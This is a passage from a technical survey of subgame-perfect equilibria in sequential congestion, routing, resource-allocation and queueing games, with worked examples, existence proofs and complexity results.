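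Suppose an SPE outcome were not a Nash equilibrium. Some player could then gain by switching from a to b while everyone else stayed put. Earlier players have already moved, so we can treat this player as the first mover in the remaining game. If the player had chosen b during sequential play, later players would have reacted, but by the lemma the final load on b would have been no higher than after the switch. The player would therefore have gained by choosing b in the sequential game too, which contradicts the assumption that a was part of an SPE.

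Milchtaich proved the lemma by induction on the number of players. Later players care only about how many people have already chosen each resource, not the order in which they chose, so he could compare situations that differ in one choice at a time.

To deal with ties, he changed the costs slightly so that no ties remained and no strict preference was reversed. The unique SPE of the altered game is also an SPE of the original, and its outcome is a Nash equilibrium in both. The theorem therefore guarantees only that each order of moves has at least one SPE whose outcome is a Nash equilibrium. A crowding game with ties may have other SPEs whose outcomes are not.

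### Which Nash equilibria sequential play can reach

Some Nash equilibria of crowding games never arise from sequential play. Suppose two drivers prefer different roads, but each would rather have the other road alone than share their favourite. They are in equilibrium if each has taken the road the other prefers, since a driver who switched would have to share. In sequential play, the first driver takes their favourite road, and the second driver then takes theirs.

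Milchtaich showed that an equilibrium can arise from some order of play if it is strong, meaning that no group of players could all gain by changing their choices together. A strong equilibrium cannot contain a ring of players who each prefer the next player's resource, because they could all gain by swapping. At least one player therefore envies nobody. That player can choose first, and the same argument then selects the next player from those who remain.

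The condition is not necessary, as an example with roads A, B and C shows. Three players choose in numerical order:

- Player 1 likes A best but only when alone there, and otherwise wants B.
- Player 2 likes B best and C second, in both cases only when alone.
- Player 3 likes B best when alone there, and otherwise accepts A, even with company.

If player 1 took A, player 2 would take B and player 3 would join player 1 on A. Player 1 therefore takes B, player 2 takes C, and player 3 takes A. Players 1 and 3 would both be better off if they swapped roads, and player 2 would be no worse off. That arrangement is also a Nash equilibrium, but this order of play does not lead to it.

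The theorem also requires that players avoid crowds. In *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, Milchtaich and Zalkind studied identical resources with some players who avoid crowds and some who seek them. Suppose there are two resources, and one crowd-avoider chooses before two crowd-seekers. The first crowd-seeker joins the crowd-avoider, correctly expecting the second to follow, so all three share a resource. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the crowd-avoider would gain by moving to the empty resource. If the crowd-seekers choose first, they share one resource and the crowd-avoider takes the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. Milchtaich and Zalkind proved that every pure Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from an order in which crowd-seekers go first. Some of these games have no pure Nash equilibrium, such as the simultaneous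 game with two resources and one player of each type, which is equivalent to matching pennies.

### Ties in networks

Routes on a network can overlap, and an SPE outcome may then not be a Nash equilibrium, even if all players are alike. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) gives an example with two travellers. The metro takes 6 minutes. The alternative is a bicycle ride followed by either a short walk of 1 minute or a scenic walk of 2 minutes. There is only one bicycle, and the ride takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two.

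| Player 1 takes | Player 2's time by metro | Player 2's time by bicycle and short walk | Player 2's reply in one SPE | Player 1's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 6 | 4 | Bicycle, short walk | 6 |
| Bicycle, short walk | 6 | 6 | Bicycle, short walk | 6 |
| Bicycle, scenic walk | 6 | 6 | Metro | 5 |

In this SPE, player 1 takes the scenic walk, although both travellers care only about time. Player 2 would take the bicycle if player 1 chose the short walk, but takes the metro if player 1 chooses the scenic one. Both replies are best responses because player 2 is indifferent in each case. The outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because with player 2 still on the metro, player 1 would switch to the short walk and arrive after 4 minutes.

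The example also raises doubts about SPE as a prediction. To choose correctly, player 1 must guess how player 2 will break the ties, and player 1 can't work this out from the costs.

Groenland and Schäfer proved that if there are no ties and all players share an origin and a destination, the SPE outcomes on an extension-parallel network are exactly the Nash equilibria. The Nash equilibrium is then unique apart from who takes which route. An extension-parallel network is built from single edges by repeatedly placing two networks side by side or adding one edge before or after a network. The bicycle network is of this type.

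The proof of this equivalence starts from greedy play, in which each player takes the lowest-cost route given the earlier choices and ignores later players. On these networks, greedy play leads to a Nash equilibrium. By induction on the number of players, if the first player takes any route on the equilibrium list, the others take the remaining routes. Suppose the first player took a route not on the list and the outcome were not a Nash equilibrium. The later players would be in equilibrium among themselves, so only the first player could gain by switching. Such a switch would lead to a Nash equilibrium, so the new route would be on the list. The first player could then have taken it at the start for the same lower cost, which contradicts subgame perfection.

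Even with ties, every Nash equilibrium on such a network is an SPE outcome. Some SPE outcomes are unstable, but the worst-off player's cost in them is always the lowest that any arrangement can achieve, which is 6 minutes in the bicycle example.

### Players with limited foresight

Groenland and Schäfer also considered players who look only part of the way ahead. In a k-lookahead outcome, each player chooses as if the game would end after the next k − 1 players. Greedy play is the case k = 1, and full backward induction is the case in which k is the number of players. On extension-parallel networks without ties, the k-lookahead outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria for every k.

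Lookahead still affects who gets the best route, but looking further ahead does not always help. Suppose four players choose between two roads with costs of x and x + 0.5 per player when x players use them. Two players always end up on each road, with a cost of 2 on the first and 2.5 on the second. A first mover who considers only the next two players (k = 3) expects two players on the first road and one on the second, with costs of 2 and 1.5, so this player takes the second road and ends up with a cost of 2.5. A first mover with k = 1, 2 or 4 takes the first road and has a cost of 2. Only full lookahead guarantees the first player the lowest cost in every such game.

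The equivalence breaks down on two pairs of parallel roads in series. In Groenland and Schäfer's example, three players choose between roads r and s for the first stage and between t and u for the second. If all three took the same road, each would pay at least 100 there. The other costs per user are:

| | r | s | t | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Two users | 3 | 4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

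A greedy first player takes r and t, which initially cost 2.1, but this cost rises to 4.1 when another player joins on r. A far-sighted first player takes s and t at a cost of 3.1, and nobody else uses either road. The other two players both take r and u, at a cost of 6.2 each. This outcome is still a Nash equilibrium, but no order of greedy play produces it.

### Blocking moves

SPE outcomes can be unstable because of ties, but also because an early mover may take a resource just to keep later players off it. Once those players have chosen something else, the early mover would rather give that resource up.

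Milchtaich used a game of this kind to show that the theorem on crowding games does not extend to all congestion games. Players in this game maximize their payoffs. Resource 1 gives 10 to a lone user and 0 to each of two users. Resources 2, 3 and 4 give a lone user 3, 2 and −1, respectively. Any heavier use gives each user less than −10. Each of three players may choose resource 1, 2 or 3 alone, the pair {1, 4} or the triple {2, 3, 4}.

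If player 1 took only resource 1, player 2 would take {2, 3, 4} and get 4. Player 3 could then do no better than share resource 1, which would leave player 1 with 0. In the unique SPE, player 1 takes {1, 4} and gets 9. This rules out {2, 3, 4} for player 2, so players 2 and 3 take resources 2 and 3. Given those choices, player 1 would drop resource 4 in the simultaneous game and get 10.

The same thing can happen in a road network with two players. Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019), in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, describe a network with junctions A, B and C between the origin and the destination. With x users, the roads cost:

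- x on one road from the origin to A, and 2x on a second
- x from A to B, and x from C to the destination
- nothing from A to C, from B to C, or from B to the destination
- 4x on a direct road from the origin to the destination.

In one SPE, player 1 takes the lower-cost road to A and continues through B and C, using both of the costly roads beyond A, for a total cost of 3. Player 2 would then have a cost of at least 4 through A, and takes the direct road at a cost of 4. If player 1 had gone straight from B to the destination, player 2 would have travelled through A and C, and the extra traffic on the road to A would have kept player 1's cost at 3. With player 2 on the direct road, the detour through C only adds to player 1's cost, and in the simultaneous game player 1 would skip it and reduce that cost to 2.

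As Correa and colleagues point out, small changes to the costs can make the equilibrium unique. One way is to add a small ε to the cost per user on the second road to A, the free road from A to C, and the free road from B to the destination. The direct road then costs player 2 strictly less than any route through A, and player 1 strictly prefers the detour. The outcome is as unstable as before, so the good behaviour of tie-free games on extension-parallel networks does not extend to all networks.

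### The sequential price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In *The Curse of Simultaneity*, Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed a sequential price of anarchy, which replaces the worst Nash equilibrium with the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome over all orders of play. They argued that many bad Nash equilibria depend on implausible coordination and would disappear if players chose in turn.

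Paes Leme and colleagues' leading example is a cost-sharing game, where each user pays less when more players share a resource. One machine costs slightly more than 1 in total, another costs n, and users split the cost equally. If all n players are on the expensive machine, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone would pay slightly more. In sequential play, early movers can take the cheap machine and rely on the others to follow. For cost-sharing games in general, Paes Leme and colleagues proved that sequential play lowers the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost from n to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows logarithmically in n. Later work by Bilò and colleagues, summarized by Correa and colleagues, showed that this improvement depends on the absence of ties, since with ties the ratio can again be close to n.

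In ordinary congestion games, sequential play helps small groups but can harm large ones. In *The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players*, de Jong and Uetz (2019) found the exact sequential price of anarchy for two and three players when each resource's cost is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users. Correa and colleagues studied symmetric linear routing, where all players share an origin and destination and each edge's cost is proportional to its load.

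| Game | Players | Worst Nash equilibrium | Worst SPE outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine congestion games | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| | 3 | 2.5 | 1039/488, about 2.13 |
| | 4 | 2.5 | more than 2.55 |
| Symmetric linear routing | 2 | 8/5 | 7/5 |
| | n | (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), always below 2.5 | no constant bound; grows at least like √n |

A simple game attains the ratio of 1.5. Player 1 chooses between resources 1 and 2, and player 2 between resources 2 and 3. When x players use a resource, each has a cost of x on resources 1 and 2, and 2x on resource 3. The best arrangement puts player 1 on resource 1 and player 2 on resource 2, for a total cost of 2. But player 1, moving first, is indifferent and may take resource 2. Player 2 would then have a cost of 2 either way and may take resource 3, which brings the total to 3. Slightly lower costs for resources 2 and 3 can make this outcome the only one.

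For three players, de Jong and Uetz reduced the problem to a finite computation. A worst case needs only two actions for player 1, one from the best arrangement and one from the SPE. Player 2 then needs three actions, one from the best arrangement and a reply to each of player 1's. By the same reasoning, player 3 needs seven. Resources that belong to exactly the same actions can be merged, which leaves at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 resources. A linear program can then find the costs that maximize the ratio. With four players, the last player would need 43 actions and there could be 2⁵⁵ − 1 resources, too many for this method. The bound of 2.55 comes from a search over smaller games.

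### How the ratio becomes unbounded

Correa and colleagues showed that no constant bounds the ratio in symmetric linear routing by building a network for any target ratio R that is a large enough square number. The network has R stages in series, each with many parallel roads that cost 1/R per user. Free links let a driver use several roads of the same stage in turn. In the best arrangement, nearly every player drives alone on one road per stage, at a total cost of R × 1/R = 1 each.

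In the bad SPE, nearly every player wastefully crosses √R roads in each stage and shares each road with √R − 1 others, for a total cost of R × √R × √R/R = R. If one player deviates, the next players crowd onto that player's roads until at least one of those roads in every stage has R users. The deviator's cost is then also at least R, so the deviator gains nothing.

The threat of crowding is credible because the network is designed to keep the cost low for the players who carry it out. Each of them joins the deviator in a single stage, at a cost of 1, and takes an empty road in the other R − 1 stages, for a total cost of 2 − 1/R. A player who refused would share a road in every stage, because of how the remaining players break ties, and would incur a total cost of at least 2. Carrying out the threat is therefore a best response, and the profile is subgame-perfect.

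The same game also has an SPE with the lowest possible total cost, so the bad SPE depends on how players break ties. Correa and colleagues left open whether the ratio is bounded for symmetric congestion games without ties. It is bounded on extension-parallel networks because the SPE outcomes there are Nash equilibria.

### How hard an SPE outcome is to compute

Kuhn's theorem guarantees an SPE, but players may be unable to find it. Correa and colleagues proved that computing an SPE outcome is NP-hard in symmetric linear routing, even with two players. A pure Nash equilibrium of the same game is easy to find with a minimum-cost flow.

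The proof converts any graph into a network with one special road for each node. Player 1 wants to drive over all the special roads because this raises their cost too much for player 2, who then stays off an entry road that both would otherwise share. The lowest-cost way to do so is to visit every node exactly once, along a Hamiltonian path. Player 1's cost in the SPE shows whether the graph has such a path, and deciding this is a standard NP-complete problem.

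Paes Leme and colleagues showed that finding an SPE in congestion games with many players is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but unlimited time. Groenland and Schäfer give this difficulty as one reason to study limited lookahead, since k-lookahead outcomes are easy to compute for any fixed k.

### Games without a last move

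Backward induction starts from the last move, but a game that can continue forever may not have a last move. Such a game may have no equilibrium, even with a single player. Suppose a driver can leave on any day. The driver's loss is 1/t for leaving on day t and 1 for never leaving. Leaving a day later always reduces the loss, and never leaving is worse than leaving on day 2, so no plan is optimal, even a randomized one.

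Checking a plan one decision at a time also becomes unreliable in an infinite game. Suppose leaving costs 1 on any day and never leaving costs nothing. A driver who plans to leave at every opportunity saves nothing by changing any single decision, because that only delays leaving by a day, but saves 1 by changing all of them. This cannot happen in a finite game, because any profitable change of plan includes at least one change that is profitable on its own somewhere in the tree.

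In 1983, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine restored existence by requiring costs to be continuous at infinity. This means that if two plays of the game agree for the first T periods, a player's costs in them differ by at most a bound that shrinks to zero as T grows, so events in the distant future hardly matter. Discounted costs are the standard example. If costs in each period lie between 0 and M, and each period counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ < 1, the difference is at most Mδᵀ/(1 − δ).

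With perfect information and finitely many options at each move, existence follows from backward induction on shortened games:

1. For each T, fix the moves after period T arbitrarily. The rest is a finite game, so it has a pure SPE.
2. As T grows, select a sequence of these equilibria in which the prescribed move at every branching point eventually stops changing. This is possible because each point has only finitely many options. The moves on which the sequence settles form a profile of the infinite game.
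3. Suppose a player could save some amount d by deviating from this profile in some subgame. By continuity at infinity, most of the saving must come from the first K periods, for some K. For large T, the equilibrium of the shortened game prescribes the same moves in those periods, so the deviation would be profitable there too. This is a contradiction.

Travel time does not meet the condition if drivers can circle forever, because a driver who has circled for T steps may arrive at the next step or never. It can still meet the condition with an endless stream of drivers if each driver chooses once and their travel time is settled within a fixed number of periods, because later events then do not affect it.

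When the first player has a continuum of options, even a two-move game may have no SPE unless the second player breaks a tie in the first player's favour. Suppose a haulier first sends a load of x tonnes over a bridge, with x anywhere between 0 and 4. A driver then chooses between the bridge, at cost x, and a ring road, at cost 3. The haulier's cost is x if the driver takes the ring road and x + 5 if the driver takes the bridge. The driver prefers the ring road when x is above 3 and is indifferent when x is exactly 3. If the driver would take the bridge at 3, the haulier wants a load just above 3, but there is no smallest such load, so the haulier has no best choice. If the driver would take the ring road at 3, the haulier's best choice is exactly 3 tonnes, and the game has an SPE.

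Harris (1985), in *Existence and Characterization of Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, proved that an SPE exists under three conditions that allow both infinite horizons and a continuum of options. The space of histories must be compact, so a limit of possible plays is itself possible. Payoffs must be continuous. If an option is available after one history, similar options must be available after all nearby histories (lower hemicontinuity). Harris's proof constructs the set of all plays that can result from an SPE.

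Harris's theorem requires continuous payoffs, and queues can violate this condition. If two cars reach a queue that releases one car per minute, the one that arrives an instant earlier goes straight through and the other waits a minute. A tiny change in departure time can therefore change a car's travel time by a minute, so the theorem does not apply.

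## Simultaneous moves in every period

If several players move at once in each period, backward induction must solve a simultaneous game at each step instead of only comparing one player's options. Each of these games has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so a game of finite length always has an SPE if players may randomize. A pure SPE may not exist, even in congestion games that have a pure equilibrium both when everyone chooses at once and when players choose one at a time.

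### Stage games with later costs

Suppose a game lasts T periods. In each period all players choose actions simultaneously, and then everyone learns what the others did. After any history, the last period is an ordinary simultaneous game. Once we pick a Nash equilibrium for it, every combination of actions in period T − 1 gives each player a definite total cost, which is the cost in that period plus the cost of the play that follows (the continuation cost). These totals define a simultaneous game for period T − 1, and we repeat the procedure back to the first period.

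If only one player moves, solving such a game means choosing the action with the lowest total. With two or more movers, the game may have no pure equilibrium. For example, two drivers leave a depot by the north or the south gate. The gates cost nothing, and the drivers have no choices in the second period, but their costs in that period depend on the gates they used:

| | Driver 2: north | Driver 2: south |
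|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: north** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Driver 1: south** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first period is now a game of matching pennies. Driver 1 wants to use the same gate as driver 2, but driver 2 wants to use a different gate from driver 1, so the game has no pure SPE. It does have a mixed SPE in which each driver chooses between the gates with equal probability, because both gates then give each driver an expected cost of 1.5.

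Whether a pure SPE exists can also depend on which equilibrium is played later. Suppose that after choosing gates, the drivers play the simultaneous game with a bridge and a ring road, in which either driver may get the bridge in equilibrium. If driver 1 gets the bridge when both chose the same gate and driver 2 gets it when they chose different gates, the first period is again a form of matching pennies. If driver 1 always gets the bridge, the gates make no difference and a pure SPE exists. A proof that a game has no pure SPE must therefore rule out every combination of later equilibria.

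### Randomizing over a finite horizon

With finitely many players, periods and actions, an SPE in randomized strategies exists. In the last period, each history leads to a finite simultaneous game, which has a mixed equilibrium by Nash's theorem. If we fix one such equilibrium for each history and add its expected costs to the costs of the period before, we get a finite game for each history in that earlier period, and Nash's theorem applies again. After T rounds, every player has a rule for randomizing at every history, and these rules form an SPE.

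Each rule is a best response given the continuation costs, so no player can gain by changing a single decision. In a finite game, this means no player can gain by changing several decisions either, so the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof also yields a pure SPE if every game that arises in it has a pure equilibrium. This holds if each of those games has a potential.

### Why a potential for each period is not enough

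Costs that have a potential within each period may not have one once continuation costs are added. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) show this in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* with Markov games, which have finitely many states. In each period, the players see the state and simultaneously choose actions, which together with the state determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Players maximize their expected discounted rewards, and a policy specifies what a player does in each state.

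One example has two states. Player A receives 2 per period in the first state and nothing in the second, and player B receives the reverse. Actions don't affect the rewards within a state, so each state trivially has a potential. However, play stays in the same state if the players choose the same action and switches otherwise. Player A wants to stay in the first state and leave the second, and player B wants the opposite. They are therefore playing matching pennies over the next state and have no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

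If player i is counted as the last to enter, Rosenthal's potential is i's cost plus the potential of the other players on their own. A switch by i leaves the others' potential unchanged in a static game, but in a dynamic game it can change what they do later, and so their potential too. This is why the potential rises by 3 in the three-player network with an early and a late link, although player 1's cost rises by only 1. The other 2 comes from player 2's reaction, which raises the potential of players 2 and 3 on their own from 18 to 20.

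An exact potential can fail to exist even if the players have similar interests. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, the players stay in a first state only as long as both choose action 0, and otherwise move to a second state forever. Rewards in the first state have a potential φ, and player i's reward is φ plus a term uᵢ that depends only on the other player's action. If the players choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, and the discount factor is γ, player i's expected total from the first state is

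(φ + uᵢ) / (1 − γpq).

A player's own policy affects how long play stays in the first state and therefore how often that player collects uᵢ, so the term no longer depends only on the other player.

### Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, each starting state has a potential, which is a function of the players' policies. When one player alone changes policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected total payoff. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every such game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies. They start from a policy profile with the highest potential, where no player can gain by deviating. With the others' policies fixed, each player faces a single-player decision problem, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Switching to that policy changes neither the player's payoff nor the potential. The new profile therefore still has the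 highest potential, and the next player can switch in the same way. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) also finds a pure equilibrium at the maximum of the potential.

In the resulting profile, each player's strategy is a best response to the others from every starting state. The profile is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), because a player gains nothing by using more of the history when the opponents' strategies depend only on the current state.

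If every state's rewards have a potential, either of two further conditions is sufficient for a Markov potential game:

- The players' actions do not affect the next state. Commuters who play a congestion game every day, with costs that depend on the weather, meet this condition.
- Each player's rewards are the state's potential plus a term that depends only on the others' actions, and a player's own policy does not change the expected discounted sum of these terms. This holds if all players always receive the same reward.

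Under the first condition, a pure SPE exists even if the whole game has no potential. What players do today doesn't affect their continuation costs, so they can play a pure equilibrium of each day's game. Neither condition holds in general for adaptive players in a network, where the state includes every player's position and so changes with each move.

A game can also have a potential overall without having one in every state. In a third example, the players first play a game in which one gains what the other loses. In the next period, each receives the reward the other received in the first, scaled up to offset discounting. Their total discounted rewards are therefore equal, so their interests do not conflict over the two periods together.

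### Choosing resources in phases

*Dynamic resource allocation games* (Avni, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2020) studies players who collect resources one at a time, and uses SPE as its notion of stability. Each player needs to complete one of several sets of resources, such as the edges of a path. In each phase of the game, every player who has not finished picks one more resource. A scheduler assigns each player a turn within the phase. Players with the same turn choose simultaneously, and everyone sees the choices made in earlier turns and phases. The final cost of a resource depends on how many players have picked it, regardless of when.

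When players choose in phases, a player can gain by delaying. In one network, player 1 must go left or right, player 2 chooses next, and players 3 and 4 then avoid player 2's side. If player 1 chooses a side immediately, player 2 takes the other, and players 3 and 4 join player 1, whose cost is then 4. A detour that costs 0.5 lets player 1 wait until the next phase and follow player 2 instead, for a total cost of 3.5.

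If every player has a separate turn, backward induction gives a pure SPE. If all players move in the same turn and need only one resource each, the game is a simultaneous congestion game and has a pure equilibrium by Rosenthal's theorem. Avni and colleagues show that some games with schedules between these extremes have no pure SPE.

Their first counterexample has four roads, a, b, c and d. When x players use a road, the cost to each player is 4.5x on a, 2.5x on b, 3x on c and 4x on d. Player 1 chooses between a and c, and player 2 simultaneously chooses between b and d. Player 3 then chooses between b and c, and then player 4 chooses between c and d.

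| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3's reply | Player 4's reply | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | c | d | 4.5 | 2.5 | Player 1, to c |
| c, b | b | d | 3 | 5 | Player 2, to d |
| c, d | b | c | 6 | 4 | Player 1, to a |
| a, d | b | c | 4.5 | 4 | Player 2, to b |

Players 3 and 4 never face a tie, so only these replies are possible in an SPE. Given these replies, the first turn is a version of matching pennies. In the mixed SPE, player 1 takes a with probability 0.4 and player 2 takes b with probability 0.5. If the players chose one at a time, in any order, Milchtaich's theorem on crowding games would guarantee an SPE whose outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

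The second counterexample shows how a later player's reaction destroys an equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 choose simultaneously between three routes:

- Route A consists of roads a and a′, which cost x and 0.75x.
- Route B consists of roads b and b′, which cost x and a constant 1.25.
- Route C is a single road, which costs x + 2/3.

Player 3 then takes either route C or the two roads a′ and b. If all three players chose simultaneously, it would be an equilibrium for players 1, 2 and 3 to take A, B and C, with costs of 1.75, 2.25 and about 1.67. When player 3 chooses last, player 2 prefers to switch to C. Player 3's cost would then be about 2.67 on C but 2.5 on a′ and b, so player 3 takes a′ and b, and player 2's cost falls to about 1.67. With player 3's replies taken into account, the best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. These responses form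 a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no pair of pure choices by players 1 and 2 is an equilibrium.

Avni and colleagues extend this example to a game in which all players have the same options. They add a fourth player and some high-cost resources that sort the players into different roles in the first phase. The same cycle then appears.

A pure SPE always exists if all players have the same options, each player needs only one resource, and costs increase with the load. The proof starts from a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game and assigns the lowest-cost places to the players who choose earliest. If a player takes a place assigned to a later player, the later player takes the place left free, so the deviator's cost does not fall. Joining a resource that already has its equilibrium number of users is unprofitable because of the extra load, as in the simultaneous game.

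Cost-sharing games, by contrast, have a pure SPE for every schedule if each player needs only one resource, even if the players have different options. Under this condition, the simultaneous game always has a strong equilibrium, and every strong equilibrium is the outcome of an SPE. Simultaneous congestion games with one resource per player also have strong equilibria, but the example with four roads shows that this does not guarantee an SPE.

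A cost-sharing game in which each player needs two resources may have no pure SPE. In a four-player example, the first three players choose simultaneously, and the fourth then joins the pair of resources that is cheapest to share. Whatever the first three choose, at least one player can pay less by switching. A player who bears the full cost of 10 for a pair can switch to another pair and pay 9, and a player who pays 5 can switch to a pair that attracts the fourth player and pay 4.

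Deciding whether a dynamic resource allocation game has a pure SPE is PSPACE-complete. To prove hardness, Avni and colleagues attach the rock-paper-scissors example to a sequential game whose first player has a low cost only if a given logical formula is true. That player can also join the example as player 3. If the formula is true, the player prefers to stay out and an SPE exists; otherwise, the player joins and none exists. It is equally hard to decide whether an authority with a limited budget can find a schedule that gives the game an SPE. All these results also hold for games in which players must pick resources in a certain order, as drivers do when they build a route edge by edge.

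### Tightening bounds on what players will accept

The finite-horizon theorem does not apply directly to the dynamic network congestion games of Bertrand and colleagues, because players may move in cycles and the game has no last round.

It is still enough to check deviations one decision at a time. A player who never reaches the target has infinite cost, so a profitable deviation must reach it after finitely many moves. If there are profitable deviations, at least one of them departs from the original strategy the fewest times. Its last departure must lower the player's cost on its own, because otherwise removing it would give a profitable deviation with fewer departures.

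The procedure works backwards through the number of players who have arrived, which never falls. It starts with positions where everyone has arrived, continues with those where one player is still travelling, and so on. For every joint move by the players, it keeps a bound on each player's remaining cost, including the cost of that move. A course of play is consistent if everyone eventually arrives and no player's remaining cost ever exceeds the bound. The bounds for each group of positions develop as follows:

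1. At first, a player who has arrived has a bound of zero and a player who is still travelling has no limit.
2. To update player i's bound for a joint move, keep the others' moves fixed and consider each edge i could take. Add its cost to the highest cost that i could still incur in any consistent play afterwards. The smallest of these sums is the new bound.
3. Lower bounds may make some courses of play inconsistent, which may lower the bounds further. Repeat until nothing changes.
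4. If some possible move leads to a position with no consistent play, the position before it has no SPE either, and its bounds fall to minus infinity.

The second step uses the highest remaining cost because the other players may respond to a deviation with the continuation that is worst for the deviator. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, this continuation must itself be consistent, so the other players cannot gain by abandoning it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a course of play is the outcome of an SPE if and only if it is consistent with the final bounds.

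The earlier example of two players at a junction, with a street that costs 10x and a loop that costs 1, shows the procedure at work. A player left alone can take the street for 10, so any plan to loop first is inconsistent. With both players at the junction, the first update gives these bounds:

| Other player's move | Own total after taking the street | Own total after taking the loop | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
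| Street | 20 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 11 |
| Loop | 10 | No limit yet | 10 |

If both players take the street, each has a cost of 20, which exceeds the bound of 11. If both loop, each has a total cost of at least 11, which exceeds the bound of 10. In the only consistent plays, one player takes the street at once, at a cost of 10, and the other loops exactly once, at a cost of 11. Another update changes nothing, so these are the two SPE outcomes.

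The procedure always stops, but it may need a lot of memory. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the problem is in 2EXPSPACE, so the memory needed grows at most doubly exponentially with the length of the input. One reason the bound is so high is that the input gives the number of players in binary. Twenty digits can specify a million players, and n players can occupy V nodes in Vⁿ ways. If the input lists the players individually, the bound falls to EXPSPACE, which is singly exponential. The procedure can also find the lowest and highest total cost of any SPE.

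### A network with no pure SPE

The procedure decides whether a particular game has a pure SPE, but does not guarantee that one exists. The four-road example from Avni and colleagues yields a dynamic network congestion game without one, although they do not give this counterexample. Markey (2023), in *Computing the price of anarchy in atomic network congestion games*, described it as open whether a pure SPE always exists in these games, and no later paper appears to answer the question.

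Double the costs of the four roads to 9x, 5x, 6x and 8x, so that they are whole numbers, and let all four roads end at the target. All four players start at the same origin, where free edges lead to four different nodes. Further free edges lead from these nodes to the entrances of the roads:

- From node 1, a player immediately chooses the way to road a or road c.
- From node 2, a player immediately chooses the way to road b or road d.
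- From node 3, a player first crosses one edge, then chooses the way to b or c.
- From node 4, a player first crosses two edges, then chooses c or d.

Suppose the ways are just long enough for every player to reach a road after three rounds. In the subgame that starts after player 1 has gone to node 1, player 2 to node 2, and so on, players 1 and 2 choose simultaneously, player 3 chooses after seeing their moves, and player 4 chooses last. All four then cross their roads in the same round, so the costs are exactly twice those in the original example, and the subgame has no pure SPE.

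The whole game therefore has no pure SPE either, although all players have the same origin, target and costs. It does have a pure Nash equilibrium, like every dynamic network congestion game. It also has an SPE in randomized strategies, because the network has no cycles before the target and everyone arrives within five rounds.

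## One shared queue: whether to join and when to arrive

In a FIFO queue with a single server, later arrivals cannot delay a customer who has already joined. Customers who only decide whether to join can therefore ignore everyone behind them, and an SPE exists even if new customers keep arriving forever. The reasoning is harder if later customers can slow or overtake earlier ones, or if customers choose when to arrive.

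### Naor's queue

The standard model comes from Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969). Customers arrive at random, λ per minute on average, and a single server can handle μ customers per minute on average. Service times are exponentially distributed, so the current service is expected to take another 1/μ minutes however long it has already lasted. Each customer sees the queue on arrival and either joins it or leaves for good. Service brings a reward R, and every minute spent waiting or in service costs C.

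A customer who finds n others has to sit through n + 1 services, including their own, so the expected net gain from joining is R − (n + 1)C/μ. If R = 10, C = 2 and μ = 1, the gains are:

| Others found on arrival | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from joining | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Naor assumes that customers join when joining and leaving are equally good, so they join if they find at most four others. In general, the queue stops growing at the largest whole number that does not exceed Rμ/C, which is 5 here.

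This calculation doesn't depend on other customers' plans, because those ahead have already joined and those who come later go to the back. The threshold rule is therefore a best response at every queue length, whatever strategies the others follow, and so an SPE. Each customer's problem can be solved on its own, so we don't need backward induction, which would require a last customer to start from. A customer who finds four others is indifferent, so there are also SPEs in which such a customer joins with some other probability. With R = 11, no customer would be indifferent, and there would be only one SPE.

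The threshold doesn't depend on the arrival rate either, and Naor took this as a sign that it could not be best for customers as a group. A customer who joins delays only those who arrive later. If one customer arrives per minute on average, the equilibrium threshold of 5 gives customers a combined gain of about 3.33 per minute, and a threshold of 2 would give 4.67. A toll of more than 4 and at most 6 would lead customers to adopt the lower threshold.

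### Queue lengths that never occur

Naor's queue has other Nash equilibria. Suppose every customer follows the rule "join unless there are exactly five others". If the queue starts empty, it never grows beyond five, so nobody ever finds six. Under this rule, a customer who did find six would join at an expected loss of 4, so the rule is not an SPE. It is still a Nash equilibrium because this mistake never occurs and so doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

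Hassin and Haviv (2002), in *Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection in observable queues*, proposed a version of subgame perfection for games like this, in which infinitely many identical players each see the state of the system and act. When all of them use the same strategy, the state follows a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Some states may be transient, which here means they have zero long-run probability. A player's payoff is an average over states, weighted by long-run probability, so a Nash equilibrium requires good choices only in the states that keep recurring, while a subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires them in the transient states.

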